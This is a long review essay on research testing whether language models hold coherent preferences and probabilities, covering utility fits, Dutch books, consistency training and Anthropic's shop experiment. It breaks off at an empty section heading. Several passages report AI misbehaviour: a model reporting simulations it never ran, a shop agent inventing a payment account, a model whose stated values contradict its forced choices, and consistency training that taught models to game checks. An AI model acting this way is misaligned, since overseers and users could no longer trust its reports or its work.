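Earlier experiments, including one by Chen and co-authors (2023), found that language models chose rationally in narrow tasks such as dividing a budget. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 very different outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

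The first test measured how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular. A model that answered at random would give circular preferences a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

Next they fitted a utility function. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome $x$ a bell curve of possible utilities with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

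$$\Phi(d), \quad \text{with} \quad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

$\Phi(d)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should pick the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. Answers about some pairs therefore predict answers about others. When Mazeika and colleagues tested these predictions on held-back answers, accuracy rose with model size. They usually used a model's score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, as a stand-in for its size.

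A model can rank outcomes consistently without maximizing expected utility. "Utility Engineering" tested for this by asking models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and comparing the utility fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The difference was smaller in larger models, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

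### What does a good fit leave open?

A good fit can hide a preferential gap. Suppose the formula is fitted to the agent whose choices between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album stay mixed even when a dollar is added to the egg. The plain egg could get a mean of 0 and the egg with a dollar a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.01, and the album a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 100. The formula then predicts that the agent almost always picks the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, picks the album over the plain egg 52% of the time, and picks the album over the egg with a dollar 48% of the time. These predictions match the agent's choices nearly perfectly, but the fitted model represents the gap as noise in the value of the album.

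Mazeika and colleagues treated larger models' more decisive answers as a sign that their preferences are more complete. This is weak evidence, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can use some fixed habit to choose between options that its preferences don't rank. They acknowledge that decisive answers could still form a random pattern, so they also checked for circular preferences.

They also trained simple probes to read the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the models represent something like these utilities, though not that they use them to choose. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found a gap between representation and use in a small Qwen model. A probe at layer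 26 could tell with 99% accuracy whether a text favoured short-term or long-term rewards, but altering the activity at that layer changed the model's choices much less than altering layers 19 to 22 did.

### Making one outcome better by degrees

If you pick a job over a holiday, you should still pick the job if its pay rises. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this idea from 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. They put each outcome in the middle of a scale, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A scale for a recession, for example, would range from the deepest recession to the mildest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scales, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the versions were in the right order.

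They then compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with the options in both orders. This gives 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the model picks the ladder outcome as that outcome improves. A model's score for strict monotonicity is the percentage of its curves that never fall. A fall can mean that the model's preferences are circular. For example, a model might pick a moderate recession over some statement and a mild recession over a moderate one, but pick the statement over the mild recession.

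The average score was 59.5%. Six models could answer with reasoning on, meaning that they write out their working before they answer, or with it off:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
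| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When these models had to choose between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one between 94% and 99% of the time. The inconsistency appeared when they compared the rungs with something else.

The measure is strict because a single dip at any of the six steps fails the whole curve. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average score. By the same rough calculation, GPT-5.4 Nano's 25.3% score corresponds to a dip at about one step in five.

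The score treats small and large dips the same. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, had the lowest score, at 10.1%. Yet a curve that never falls could account for 96% of the variation in its choices on average, a better fit than for almost any other model. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, so they could detect dips too small to show up in a count of 20 answers.

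In another respect the measure is lenient, since a flat curve passes. A model that always chooses winning a prize over the recession needn't change its answer when the recession is milder. A curve that stays near 50% while the outcome improves also passes, although a preferential gap would produce such a curve under the dollar test, and so would a model that always picks the first option. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat on average. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning off. Reasoning reduced that percentage for all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their gains may come from flatter curves.

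Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether a rung's position helps predict answers they had held back. It did for about 95% of ladders, so the models' choices do respond to how good the outcome is. With reasoning on, the models did best on life and species (89%, four ladders) and worst on personal freedom (39%, three ladders) and religion (43%, one ladder). These are too few ladders to conclude much about which subjects the models handle worst.

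### Testing the axioms separately

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, a model had to give the same answer when the options swapped places. For transitivity, it compared three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. For continuity, it chose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It passed if it switched to the gamble and never switched back. For independence, it chose between two options and then between the same two options, each mixed with a third.

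In several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the models were instructed to maximize their monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and can multiply will pass both tests, whatever it would have preferred otherwise, so these tests measure whether a model can maximize expected value on request. The tests of completeness and transitivity left the models freer to reveal their own rankings.

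Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave no such instruction. They asked 12 models, all without reasoning, to choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. No model favoured a portfolio with a lower return and more risk. When a model's choices on two pairs implied a ranking of three portfolios, its choice on the third pair matched that ranking at least 95% of the time for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which matched it 86% of the time.

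The choices also fitted a simple utility function with a single number $\beta$ for aversion to risk:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in per cent. If a safer portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, they score 5.6 and 7.0 when $\beta$ is 0.003, about the value for Qwen 3 8B. They score 4.5 and −1.0 when $\beta$ is 0.011, about the value for Ministral 3 8B. Both models are fairly consistent, but Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

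The models' choices were affected by features that should not matter. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio as both A and B, most models picked the same letter almost every time. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, also changed the odds between the first two. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of more than five. Economists call the condition that these odds stay the same "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is different from the independence axiom about mixing lotteries. A change in the odds needn't reverse the ranking, and Buchanan and Foster found that it mattered only when two portfolios were almost equally attractive.

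The high scores for transitivity also depend on a correction for the order of the options. Suppose a model adds 2 points to whichever portfolio it sees first and would otherwise favour portfolio X over Y by 1 point. The model then picks whichever portfolio comes first, X by 3 points or Y by 1. Averaging over the two orders removes the bonus and leaves a 1-point preference for X. This is a sensible way to estimate how the model responds to returns and risk, but it doesn't describe what an investor would get, because an investor sees only one order.

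Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion. They penalized it for making circular choices, favouring options by position and reacting to a worse third option, much as Andrews proposed for choices that fail Afriat's test. Two versions of the model came very close to their targets for $\beta$, and both almost stopped favouring options by position. One version made no circular choices, but the other's transitivity score fell from 99% before training to 96%.

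### Two ways of asking for a price

Suppose you would pay up to $300 for a hotel room that costs $200, and up to $420 for a better room that costs $260. The first room leaves you $100 better off and the second $160, so you would be indifferent between them if the second cost $60 more. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether language models give answers that agree in this way. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

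The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the average answers so that random variation between answers would not count as inconsistency. They then looked for the set of values that came closest to explaining all the answers. The values could be anything, as long as the benefit of an offer was the item's value minus its price. Even the best set missed by an average of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

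The two ways of asking gave reliably different answers for 42% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. The share of pairs in which they reliably favoured opposite offers ranged from 2% for GPT-5.5 (one of 48) to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 (six of 48).

Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest reliable disagreements but the worst fit for hotels. When a model's answers vary a lot, even a large disagreement may not stand out from the variation, so a low count of reliable disagreements can result from noise.

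The models in this experiment were estimating what someone else would pay. A model could have consistent preferences of its own and still be bad at this task. People also give different valuations when the question changes, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether people would be more consistent on the same items. Their result applies mainly to software that uses a language model to work out what a customer wants.

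### When an average ranking appears in none of the answers

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, as Buchanan and Foster did in most of their tests. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show that such averages can hide variation in a model's answers. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They wrote six versions of the test at different levels of severity and gave each version in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of answers. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so none of the variation came from sampling.

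In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's majority choices on all 21 pairs. The model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or changed which triples were circular, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

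When averaged over all 12 sets, the choices of four of the five models formed a consistent ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Averaging can produce a consistent ranking even when some of the preferences being averaged are circular. Suppose that with the options in one order, a model picks value A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and C over A 60%, which is circular. With the options in the other order, it picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60%, and A over C 90%. On average, it picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75%, and A over C 65%, which ranks A first, B second and C third.

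These results look much worse than a rate of circles below 1%, mostly because the tests count different things. Seven options contain 35 triples, and a single circular triple rules out a complete ranking, even if the model makes each of the three choices in it only 51% of the time. If each triple had an independent 1.5% chance of being circular, about 59% of sets would contain no circle, close to the 60% that Wasson and colleagues found. Circular triples tend to occur together, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher than 1.5%. Random answers would produce a complete ranking in only about one set in 400.

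Majority choices can also form a circle when every underlying ranking is orderly. Suppose a model answered a third of the time as each of the three company directors would. Its majority choices would form the same circle as the board's votes, and it would make each of those choices two thirds of the time. Some researchers think of a language model as a mixture of many possible characters, so this could explain some apparent incoherence. Wasson and colleagues tested the idea and found that a mixture of rankings could account for only 13 of the 60 sets. A mixture in which the wording of each question affects which character answers would be much harder to rule out.

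### Stated choices and conduct

In all these experiments, a model answers questions about hypothetical outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many paintings, but the fitted utilities still failed to predict a large minority of answers. These questions were also still hypothetical, so finding out whether agents keep to their goals over long tasks requires other evidence.

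Asking a model in different ways can even reveal opposite values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny favouring either country if asked outright. A forecaster would need to know which kind of answer better predicts what the model does when it helps allocate medicine, and neither experiment can show this.

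Personas also change the answers. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen 3 4B to act like a frightened person, it almost stopped gambling, even when the odds were good. Such instructions lowered compliance with the axioms only slightly. A model can therefore have fairly coherent preferences under a frightened persona that differ from those it shows without the persona.

It may also be unclear how a model interprets the question. In one example, the same Qwen model had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money and that the right answer was "Indifferent", but then answered that it preferred the $30. In another test, its minimum selling price for small household items averaged $5.17, while its maximum buying price averaged $7.89. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it. A trader could in principle exploit the model's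 prices, though they may be estimates of a fair price rather than what the model would accept or pay with real money.

### Does consistency grow with size?

The evidence that stronger models have more consistent preferences comes mostly from comparing them with much weaker ones. Mazeika and colleagues included models that did poorly on a general exam and may have failed to follow the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar divide when they asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first payment could meet. Only leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, while the small Qwen model picked the later payment about half the time. Because the deadline makes one answer correct, the result shows competence as much as settled preferences.

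Among models that can follow the question, size matters less. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training may make the small models more coherent.

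Buchanan and Foster tested a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o. The larger version was always at least as transitive, but the worse third option changed its odds more. For Llama and Qwen, this may be partly because the larger versions respond more sharply to any difference between options. So larger models seem to have fewer circular preferences, until these are already rare, but there is little sign that size alone makes models less sensitive to how a question is put. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models in any of these experiments, were among those whose answers to Ford and colleagues did not fit any single set of values.

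### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning has a clearer effect. It raised the scores of five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, by as much as 33 percentage points, and lowered the score of the sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, by nine. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning models from several families complied better with the axioms. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models least on subjects where they had been least consistent without it, such as religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning helps a model use the values it already has but doesn't supply missing ones. Neither Buchanan and Foster nor Wasson and colleagues tested models with reasoning, so their findings may not hold for such models.

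GPT-5.4 Nano became more consistent when someone changed a setting, presumably because it helps to work out what each option involves before choosing. The model didn't lose anything through its earlier inconsistency or rewrite its preferences, so the improvement didn't come from the process that the coherence argument describes.

Reasoning can also change which preferences a model has. Without reasoning, every model in Buchanan and Foster's experiment avoided risk. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models usually picked the option with the higher expected payoff without being told to. They also found that reasoning made the models more responsive to an assigned emotion, because a model told to be afraid can reason toward a choice that fits that fear.

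## Can language models be exploited through their inconsistencies?

When a model's answers conflict, someone may be able to profit by betting on one answer and against another. Suppose an agent states probabilities for several events and will buy or sell bets at those probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book against the agent, meaning a set of bets that loses it money whatever happens, exists if and only if no single probability distribution fits all the probabilities it stated.

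If some distribution fits the stated probabilities, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive average profit, so none exists. The proof of the converse uses the same geometry as the complete class theorem. If the stated probabilities lie outside the set of coherent ones, a hyperplane separates them from that set, and its slope gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

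### The largest sure profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. They look for the bets that earn the most in the worst case. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it (negative for a bet against it), the measure is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\,\big(x_i(\omega) - p_i\big)$$

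where $\omega$ is a possible outcome, and $x_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise. The limit on total stakes is necessary because a bettor with a Dutch book could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing weighted sums under constraints, finds the best stakes.

In one of their examples, a model gave a stock's next daily return a probability of 0.4000 of falling in one range, 0.3833 of falling in the range above it, and 0.8167 of falling in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a ticket on each separate range and sell the model a ticket on the combined range, where each ticket pays £1 if its event happens:

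| Bet | Return in lower range | Return in upper range | Return in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "lower" for 40.00p | +60.00p | −40.00p | −40.00p |
| Buy "upper" for 38.33p | −38.33p | +61.67p | −38.33p |
| Sell "either" for 81.67p | −18.33p | −18.33p | +81.67p |
| Total | +3.34p | +3.34p | +3.34p |

The bettor makes 3.34p on three £1 tickets, or about 0.011 per pound staked. The same number measures how far the probabilities are from coherence, because the smallest adjustment that would reconcile them is to raise the first two by 0.011 and lower the third by 0.011. Probabilities that score zero are consistent with each other but may still be inaccurate.

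### Fifteen models forecast the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a new session, as if it came from a different user.

The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 per pound staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B is older than most of the models it beat on coherence, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general ability alone does not explain coherence on this test.

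In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day. These questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's entire score in the original test. Adding questions can never lower the profit, because a bettor can ignore them, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared question sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical links were still more exploitable.

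The researchers added irrelevant remarks from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks made the forecasts more incoherent, and the worst raised the sure profit about tenfold. A gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism were among the most damaging. Some of these might count as evidence about the stock, but evidence should move all the related forecasts together.

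Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers repeated the original questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time, and averaging the repeats helped only modestly. Asking all 14 questions at once helped most, reducing the sure profit to about what rounding alone would produce.

### One conversation or many

Researchers had found incoherent forecasts in earlier models too. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, reported that models systematically deviate from the laws of probability in ways that resemble human errors. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules, including that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. They counted a violation as serious if it was at least as bad as assigning 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.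 OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the negation rule this badly on 58% of the questions they took from forecasting websites.

Their arbitrage figures can't be compared with Andrews and Sarkar's, because the two studies measure arbitrage differently. Their measure is based on a hypothetical market maker whose prices move as people trade, which makes errors near 0% and 100% count for more. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation score about 0.010, while 89% and 1% score about 0.057. Under Andrews and Sarkar's measure, both pairs score 0.05, because each total is ten percentage points away from 100%.

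The difference between separate sessions and a single one appears in other models as well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about future events. When each question had its own session, the researchers could construct Dutch books in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a set came up in one session, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can apply the rules of probability when they see the related questions together, but in separate sessions they have no record of their other answers.

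The training objective may cause part of the disagreement between sessions. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a model that predicts text perfectly. Suppose one author asserts a claim and the other denies it. The first wrote 80% of the formal texts on the subject, and the second wrote 80% of the casual ones. The model then gives the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. A bettor can use casual language to buy a ticket for 20p that pays £1 if the claim is true, then use formal language to sell it for 80p, and keep 60p whether or not the claim is true.

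More data or a larger network wouldn't remove this inconsistency, because the predictor is already perfect. It correctly treats style as evidence of who is writing, but the person asking a question can choose any style, whether or not the claim is true. The result concerns a model trained only to predict text, so later training could reduce the gap. In four small models that had received such training, Dragonevskiy still found average guaranteed profits of 0.02 to 0.15 per pound staked from asking about the same claim in two formats, one Russian and one English.

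All these tests concern beliefs. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) also covered preferences in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*. According to Andrews, they observed that incoherent probabilities leave models open to Dutch books and that intransitive rankings leave them open to money pumps, and they proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards.

### Beliefs that change over time

An agent can also lose bets when its current forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make later. Suppose that on Monday a model assigns a 60% chance to rain on Saturday. It assigns equal chances to the barometer falling or rising by Friday, and it will put the chance of rain at 70% after a fall and 30% after a rise. Its Friday forecasts average 50%, which is 10 percentage points below its Monday forecast.

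A bettor sells the model a £1 ticket on rain for 60p on Monday and buys it back on Friday, for 70p if the barometer has fallen or 30p if it has risen. The bettor loses 10p in the first case and gains 30p in the second. The bettor also places an even-money side bet that wins 20p if the barometer falls and loses 20p if it rises, which makes the total profit 10p either way.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how bad such a loss can be for an agent that can't lose more than it has. If $D$ is the largest gap between the current forecast and the average expected later forecast, for any event, then the greatest share of the agent's wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking is

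$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

In the example $D$ is 0.1, so the share is about 9%.

The same inconsistency can do harm even if nobody bets against the model. Reason and colleagues studied prediction models that have to choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for this choice are equivalent for a coherent model, but for every approximate model they tested, the formulas often selected different data. The harm from this disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. A discrepancy between the formulas has little effect on the choice if it is about equally large for every option.

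Filbry and colleagues measured language models' losses in two guessing games, one about animals and the other about invented proteins. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right answer was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of an agent using Bayes' rule exactly. Reasoning removed most of this gap, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent on the simpler protein task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly with reasoning alone and sometimes reported results of simulations it hadn't run. When it could run Python code, it matched the exact agent. These losses came from bad calculation, and better ways of calculating were enough to reduce them.

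### From stated probabilities to lost money

Nobody lost money in the stock market study, and Andrews and Sarkar stress that their "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. A deployed agent would lose money this way only if it traded at its stated probabilities and accepted either side of a bet. It may not act on those probabilities. Andrews cites Yamin and co-authors (2026), who found that a model's stated probabilities don't fully explain its decisions.

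Charging a margin can also protect an incoherent trader from sure losses. Suppose the model in the first example sells each ticket for 1.2p more than its stated probability and buys for 1.2p less. The bettor then pays 41.2p and 39.53p for the two separate tickets and receives only 80.47p for the combined one, so the sure profit of 3.34p becomes a loss of 0.26p wherever the return falls. In general, a margin of $s$ on each £1 ticket lowers the sure profit by $s$ per pound staked. A margin at least as large as Andrews and Sarkar's measure therefore rules out every Dutch book on those events.

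The necessary margin would average about 0.2p for GPT-OSS-120B, though it would be higher on some days, and about 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. A 20p margin would mean turning down many bets that the model should consider favourable. A margin also leaves all the incoherent probabilities in place, so avoiding Dutch books this way is no evidence that an agent's beliefs are coherent.

Keeping a record of earlier answers would also help. An agent is most at risk when it runs as many separate copies that spend from the same budget without knowing what prices the others have quoted.

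### The shop that sold tungsten cubes at a loss

In 2025 Anthropic let a copy of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, helped set up the shop. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. The customers tried to make Claudius misbehave, and it lost money.

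Several of the losses came from plain errors. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also passed up a profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, replying only that it would keep the request in mind.

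Claudius also lost money because customers talked it into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

This reversal is the closest thing to incoherence in the account, but it isn't a money pump. To pump Claudius, a customer would have had to buy a cube and sell it back for more, so that the shop ended up with the same cube and less cash. Anthropic describes no such trade, and customers had little opportunity to try one because the shop mostly sold things rather than buying them. A shopkeeper with coherent preferences could also have given the discounts, if it cared enough about pleasing its customers. Anthropic suspects that training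 to be helpful had roughly this effect.

However, persuasion and incoherence are not always clearly distinct. If a friendly message lowers the price of a cube without changing anything relevant to its value, the shop is putting two prices on the same thing, much as GPT-OSS-120B did when someone mentioned a phone battery. Someone could make a sure profit by buying at the lower price and finding a buyer at the higher one.

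Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, which used newer models. The developers made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and kept the cost of each item visible to it. A second agent acting as chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

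Staff could still fool the agents. One nearly obtained a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, a kind of contract that is illegal in the United States, and others tried to buy gold bars below market value. Buying cheap gold is arbitrage in the everyday sense, but it needs only a seller that doesn't know the market price. Most of the shop's improvement in profit likewise came from better information and firmer procedures. None of the changes targeted cycles or gaps in the agent's preferences. One shop can't show how often deployed agents lose money through incoherence, but its losses fit the view that agents are much easier to exploit through fraud and ignorance than through circular preferences.

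### Training against the bettor

Developers can try to make a model coherent directly instead of waiting for losses to do it. The simplest approach is to repair the model's answers after it gives them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the probabilities that would result if a bettor exploited them. This made forecasts more consistent with the rules used for the repair, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. They warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to pass the checks without giving useful forecasts. For example, answering 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

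In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained four copies of a small Qwen model to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could be sure of making from their answers. The penalty almost eliminated contradictions between claims and their negations, but two of the four copies ended up doing no better than chance on questions that required linking facts. Some collapsed models assigned 50% probability to every claim, and others gave confident, consistent answers unrelated to the truth.

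A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. In the ten runs with both penalties, accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% after training on facts alone, and eight of the ten runs remained stable. A later experiment tested the accuracy penalty without the bettor:

| Training | Sure profit from a claim and its negation (median) | Sure profit across two formats (mean) |
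|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

On its own, the accuracy penalty reduced contradictions over negation, but only the bettor reduced disagreement between formats. Training on facts alone reduced neither, and it made the model more than five times as exploitable on questions about transitive relations, such as which of several mountains is highest. This is evidence that making a model better at its task does not automatically make it coherent, at least in models this small.

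Low scores can also be misleading. Before any of this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model looked almost perfectly coherent on the main test, but it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% for most claims. Such answers can satisfy the logical rules without reflecting how much information the model has about the claims.

Andrews proposes a similar penalty for purchases, which could be based on the smallest cut in the shopper's budgets that removes the contradiction. The shopper who twice paid £5 for one basket when the other cost £4 would need a cut of 20%, so her penalty would be 0.2. GPT-3.5 already scored below 0.003 on average in tests by Chen and co-authors, though these tests involved only two goods at a time. A third penalty would measure how far investment choices fall short of Echenique and Saito's condition for expected utility.

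Andrews recommends giving the model the same problem in different words and counting any disagreement as a violation, which would target the inconsistencies between sessions. But he would test consistency only within a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster or a shopper, because it isn't clear that different roles should share the same beliefs or preferences. A model could therefore pass every such test and still have different preferences in different roles.

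If these methods work on large models, they could make the avoidance premise true of some systems. But the prediction would then depend on what developers choose to penalize, whereas Omohundro meant his to hold for any system design. Andrews points out that the choice of axioms matters, because full expected utility theory rules out preferring known odds to unknown ones, and some developers may want to keep that preference. A developer could also penalize circular preferences but not preferential gaps, or require coherent forecasts without placing any conditions on preferences.

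## Do capable systems pursue goals consistently over long tasks?

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's answers to short questions, so they provide little evidence about how it behaves over hours of work. A system can pursue a goal steadily without satisfying the axioms, and vice versa. The company board whose votes run in a circle may still vote for the factory, refuse to reopen the question and spend three years getting it built. A language model might rank all 500 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes without any circles and do nothing to bring any of them about.

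### Failing the same way or differently each time

When an AI system fails at a task, running it again can help to show why. A system that is pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while one that loses its way should fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

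$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the average attempt lies from the right result, and variance is how much the attempts differ from their average. Incoherence, in their sense, is the share of the error that comes from variance, over all the questions $q$ in a test:

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{Variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{Error}(q)}$$

Suppose that three programs estimate the length of a 100-mile route, and the error is the average squared miss:

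| Program | Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula for probabilities. If $f(c)$ is the probability that the model gives to option $c$ on one attempt, and $r$ is the right option, then

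$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(r)\big] = -\ln \bar f(r) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c \bar f(c)\ln\frac{\bar f(c)}{f(c)}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over attempts, and $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities across attempts, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. For example, if a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 90% on half its attempts and 10% on the other half, $\bar f$ gives it 50% and the bias is 0.69. The variance is 0.51, so 42% of the error is incoherent.

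*The Hot Mess of AI* calls this share "incoherence" in its conference abstract and mostly "error-incoherence" in the full paper. The second name is better because the measure covers only a model's mistakes.

### Longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models

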